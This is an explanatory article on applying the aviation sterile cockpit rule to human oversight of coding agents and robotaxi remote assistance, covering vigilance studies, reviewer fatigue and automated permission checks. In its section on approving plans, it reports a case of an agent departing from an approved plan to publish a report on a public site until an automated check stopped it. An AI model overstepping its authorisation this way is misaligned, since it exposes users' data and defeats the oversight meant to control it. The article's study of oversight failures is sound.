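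This helps the pilots' case less than it might seem to. Hart found that, across all 30 participants, those who paid full attention for longer tended to perform better, though the correlation was only marginally significant. Nobody had to work without a phone, so the experiment cannot show whether a ban would have raised or lowered scores. The system also prompted participants when a decision was needed, and someone who looked up every few minutes could catch most of what mattered. That approach would not work for a person guarding against a failure that comes without warning and must be dealt with in seconds.

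### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an automated system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed, but spent much of the trip looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The operator looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

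The Tempe crash supports a ban much more strongly than Northwest 188 does. The Northwest pilots had more than an hour to notice their mistake, and a telephone call was enough to correct it, while the Uber operator had a few seconds. Switching between a screen and the task, which worked so well for Cummings's second-best participant, is dangerous when the system can fail during a few seconds of video. A daydreaming driver might also have reacted late, but would at least have been facing the road.

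Uber already prohibited operators from using phones, as Northwest had prohibited laptops. It had cameras inside its cars, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. A few months before the crash, it also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed the person most likely to notice a colleague watching a phone. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had no effective equivalent of the duties that the sterile cockpit rule places on airlines and captains.

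### What a ban leaves, and what might help

An enforced ban can remove the phone, the laptop and the conversation about schedules, but it cannot give a person more to do, stop daydreaming, or make a system that has worked a thousand times seem likely to fail. The measures proposed for underload, mind wandering and complacency mostly change the job instead.

Short watches and rotation are the simplest measures. They should help to the extent that attention declines with time, as it did over Hart's four hours. They would do less about daydreaming that starts in the first few minutes, as it did among Casner and Schooler's pilots. Short pauses within a watch may also help. *Thoughts in Flight* cites research by Ariga and Lleras linking brief mental breaks to better vigilance, and the paper on the 2015 experiment suggests teaching people to save their daydreams for moments when nothing is due.

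Active tasks have better support, because pilots with their hands on the controls hardly daydreamed. *Thoughts in Flight* proposes automation that "checks in" when all is going well by giving the pilot a task related to the flight. It also cites an earlier study by Casner in which even perfunctory conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going restored the awareness that navigational automation had seemingly taken away. This refines the old argument for letting pilots talk, because the conversation that helped was about the flight. The Northwest pilots were also talking, which kept them awake but did not keep them aware of where they were.

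But giving a monitor more work does not always help. Altitude callouts are themselves an active monitoring task, and pilots missed a quarter of them, most often when they were busy with something else. Hart's participants had so little to do that they made work for themselves. The mission required them to be busy 1.87% of the time, and they were busy 11.4% of the time. Those who intervened more found and destroyed targets sooner, but the automation tracked targets best when people watched and left it alone. A task invented only to keep a supervisor awake could harm performance in a similar way.

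In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues used chimes to try to prompt the regular switching of attention that had worked well for Cummings's second-best participant. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to performance, and some students who were already watching the screen found them confusing. The researchers thought the chimes might have helped the most distracted student, who scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But that student's own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also the student's first. The nine students were distracted only 12% of the time, even though they too had phones, books and laptops within reach, so the trial was a weak test of whether reminders help.

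Another approach is to rely less on the person monitoring. Sellen and Horvitz recall that when autopilots first arrived, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor the pilots instead of the other way round. The two researchers recommend considering the same reversal for AI systems. Designers can also make warnings harder to miss. After Northwest 188, Delta said it would modify its equipment so that dispatchers could attach a sound to certain messages.

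## What would a sterile period look like for people who oversee AI systems?

A few writers have applied cockpit discipline to AI oversight, but only loosely. The closest proposal is a software consultant's blog post, *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model* (Schwab, 2026). It recommends that two people review an AI agent's high-risk work together in one window of about two hours a day, "treated like a cockpit phase of flight". During the window they keep to one subject, accept no interruptions, and stop on time even if the work is going well. Schwab does not name the sterile cockpit rule and relies on personal experience, not data. *The AI Pilot in Command*, a newsletter article by flyingforaliving, borrows a related idea, crew resource management, which is aviation's approach to teamwork.

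Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, comes closer in practice. It told US Senator Edward Markey that it has a "sanitized" workspace policy for the staff who advise its trucks remotely (Aurora, 2026). The policy limits irrelevant conversation, personal devices and other distracting activities, much as paragraph (b) of the FAA's rule does. But neither Schwab nor Aurora works through the rule part by part, so the mapping below, which covers approving a coding agent's actions and remotely assisting robotaxis, is new and untested.

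### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software with little step-by-step direction. It may ask the developer for approval before it runs a command or opens a file. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of these approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Some users turn the prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

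The fullest data on how people respond come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement about its coding agent. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do. Neither figure measures vigilance, because most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive developer would approve most of them too. Developers may also reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they wanted, not because it is dangerous. Still, the gap suggests that people think harder about plans, which are easier to understand than a line of code.

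Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured vigilance more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. By comparison, auto mode, in which an automated check instead of a person reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

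The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something. Developers protecting their own code might do better. Tiredness alone may not explain the drop from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who click through quickly reach more prompts and may have been careless from the start. Anthropic does not define "early" or give the size of either group. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product and reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes.

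Even if tiredness causes the whole drop, a sterile period could prevent only a small part of the failure. Out of 100 dangerous commands, fresh reviewers would catch about 17 and tired reviewers would catch 5. Keeping everyone fresh would therefore stop 12 more commands, about an eighth of the 95 that tired reviewers would approve. Compared with the study's overall catch rate of 13.6%, the gain is only three or four commands in every hundred.

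A ban on non-essential activity might not keep reviewers fresh, because the agent produces the prompts that tire them. A developer in a quiet office with no phones would still have hundreds to answer. The sterile cockpit rule exempts whatever safe operation requires, and approval prompts exist for safety, so a similar ban would exempt them too. The alerts and alarms in the FAA's 1981 table of distractions posed the same problem.

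Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user must pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. A pilot on approach has no such conflict, because flying safely is the whole job. A developer uses the agent to work on a project, and each prompt interrupts that work.

### Assisting a robotaxi from a distance

When a robotaxi meets something it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre, who answers it or suggests a path. The car normally continues to steer and brake itself. Waymo told Markey that its remote assistance agents do not watch vehicles continuously. About 70 are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Each agent takes the next request from a shared pool, usually spends a few seconds on it, and is then available for another.

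A wrong answer can still be dangerous. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

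The NTSB has not said why the agent made the mistake in the school bus incident, so the incident is not evidence of distraction. It does support Koopman's argument in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that remote assistants perform parts of the driving task. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned had said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt them.

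Whether a ban on distractions suits this job depends on how busy the assistants are. Outsiders cannot tell, because every company refused to tell Markey's office how often its assistants intervene. Mary Cummings, who ran the four-hour experiment on supervising unmanned vehicles, has drawn lessons from military drones. According to Axios, those lessons are that supervisors can get bored when things are quiet and that robotaxi monitors can be overwhelmed in an emergency.

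*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), written for the US research organisation MITRE, recommends breaks and well-designed side tasks during quiet periods. It warns that assistants assigned to particular vehicles may become less vigilant when demand is low. Aurora's policy seems to conflict with this advice, because it keeps other activities out of the workspace. A company could combine the two approaches by banning side tasks while an assistant is handling a request and allowing them between requests, much as the FAA lets pilots make non-essential conversation in cruise. But a robotaxi's request can arrive at any moment, so assistants cannot know in advance when the restricted period will begin, as pilots do when they plan their descent through 10,000 feet.

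The case for banning phones throughout is better. Rudin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which drivers took over from an automated system. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. The delay probably matters less for a remote assistant, since the car has usually stopped before it requests help.

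### The rule's parts in each job

A sterile period for these two jobs might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Airline cockpit | Approving a coding agent's actions | Assisting a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical phase | Taxi, takeoff, landing and other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise | Review of actions that are hard to undo or that reach outside the project | From the car's request until the assistant has dealt with it |
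| Who declares it | The FAA, mostly by altitude | The employer, in a fixed list of actions | The car, by asking for help |
| What is banned | Anything that safe operation does not require | The developer's other work, chat, and routine prompts from other agents | Phones, web browsing and unrelated talk |
| What the employer owes | No non-essential duties | Time for review and a limit on agents per person | Enough staff, regular breaks and fewer cars when staff are stretched |
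| What may break in | Safety messages | Warnings of damage under way | Collision alerts and more urgent requests |

The critical phase is the hardest part of the rule to copy. If every approval prompt counted as one, a developer might be in a sterile period all day, which is the problem short-haul airlines raised in 1980. The phase therefore has to depend on the consequences of the action being approved. A reasonable start is to include actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, which are the categories Anthropic's automated check tries to block. An employer could add others, such as any change to a live payment system.

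It also matters what triggers the sterile period. An altimeter works regardless of how busy the crew feels, but a robotaxi has to detect that it needs help. If it makes an error with high confidence, it sends no request and no sterile period begins. In Austin the car did request help, and the problem was the human's answer. As a partial remedy, Rudin and colleagues suggest recording where incidents often happen and prompting assistants to watch more closely as a car approaches one of those places. Like the 10,000-foot line, these places don't depend on whether the system detects its own difficulty.

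Most software changes can wait for review, unlike a robotaxi that has stopped in a traffic lane. Schwab's proposal takes advantage of this by holding an agent's high-consequence work until its reviewers are ready, so that people set the timing of the critical phase. The delay defeats much of the purpose of an agent that can work through the night.

Robotaxi work has the clearest counterpart to the employer's duties. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will put fewer robotaxis on the road if necessary. Like paragraph (a) of the FAA's rule, this limits what the company asks of its staff. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach, blocks general web browsing and requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Other practices may make careful attention harder. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks, and Waymo judges its human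 agents on speed as well as correctness. An employer that expects a developer to supervise three AI agents and still finish a full load of other work makes the kind of demand that the FAA forbids airlines to make.

Deciding which messages may interrupt should depend as little as possible on the sender's judgment, because cabin crew have often held back warnings they were unsure about. Software makes this easier, since a company can decide in advance that an alert about a collision or a mass deletion always gets through and that a notice of a finished test does not. It is harder to set a rule for a colleague with a vague worry, who still needs a way to speak up.

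Enforcement would be easier in an operations centre than in a cockpit. May Mobility records assistants' screens, and its managers watch them during shifts. Few developers are watched this way, and many would object. An employer could instead occasionally plant a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, as Anthropic did, and count how many people refuse it. Unlike a ban on phones, this would measure whether people are paying attention.

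### Fewer decisions, or no routine approvals

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design oversight around human attention. They recommend deliberately building in points where the system makes the overseer stop and think, training people to recognize signs of fatigue, and rotating staff. In a post, the Swedish research institute RISE similarly argues that people should not approve every small step, but should be able to step in "at the right level, at the right time". One way to do this is to ask people to approve plans instead of individual commands, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans seriously.

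But an agent may depart from a plan after a person has approved it. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to upload a report to a company drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped it. A careful reviewer could have approved the original upload with no hint that Claude would later try to make the report public. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, an assumption that failed in this case.

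Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argues that companies should stop relying on repeated human approval. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he predicts that people repeatedly asked to approve actions will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but gradually stop after weeks of false alarms. Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved each step. That may make people more careful about what they deploy, but it cannot stop a deletion in progress, so Amazon also relies on fixed bans on destructive actions and limits on what each agent can access.

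The Next Web gives no measurements from Amazon, but Anthropic's experiment supports Brandwine's doubts about repeated approval. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, testers blocked only six that auto mode let through. Requiring both a person and the automated check to approve every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the person would have had to answer a prompt for every action. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

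Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Automated checks also leave people with work to do. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands decisions back to the user. The user may not have been following the work, and must now judge actions the system found suspicious. People can stop approving routine actions and still supervise the agent, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but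 also interrupt the agent more often.

The two positions overlap in practice, because Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A sterile period makes more sense for those reviews than for routine prompts, since a person can reasonably give undisturbed time to the few commands left after an automated check has handled hundreds of ordinary ones. Nobody has shown how well people would judge those few. People might do much better than 17% with time, context and a stake in the outcome, but Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

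### Who else has to watch

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means catching and correcting individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases and changing the AI system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts.

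A sterile period belongs to real-time oversight, because it protects someone who is making a decision now. It can work only with support from the other layers of oversight. The developer who answers the fiftieth prompt can't easily see that reviewers' detection rates fall over a session. Someone has to collect the figures, reduce the number of prompts and change the staffing, which is systemic oversight. Someone also has to check that the employer is protecting the time it promised, as FAA inspectors check airlines. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. A company that blames a developer for approving one bad command among hundreds has arguably put the developer in that position.

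Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but European law says little about these working conditions. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and override, reverse or disregard them. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

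Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely consider whether people can meet these demands at every decision. The FAA's rule puts a duty on the employer as well as the pilot. A comparable duty for AI oversight would limit how many agents, vehicles or prompts an employer may assign to one person.
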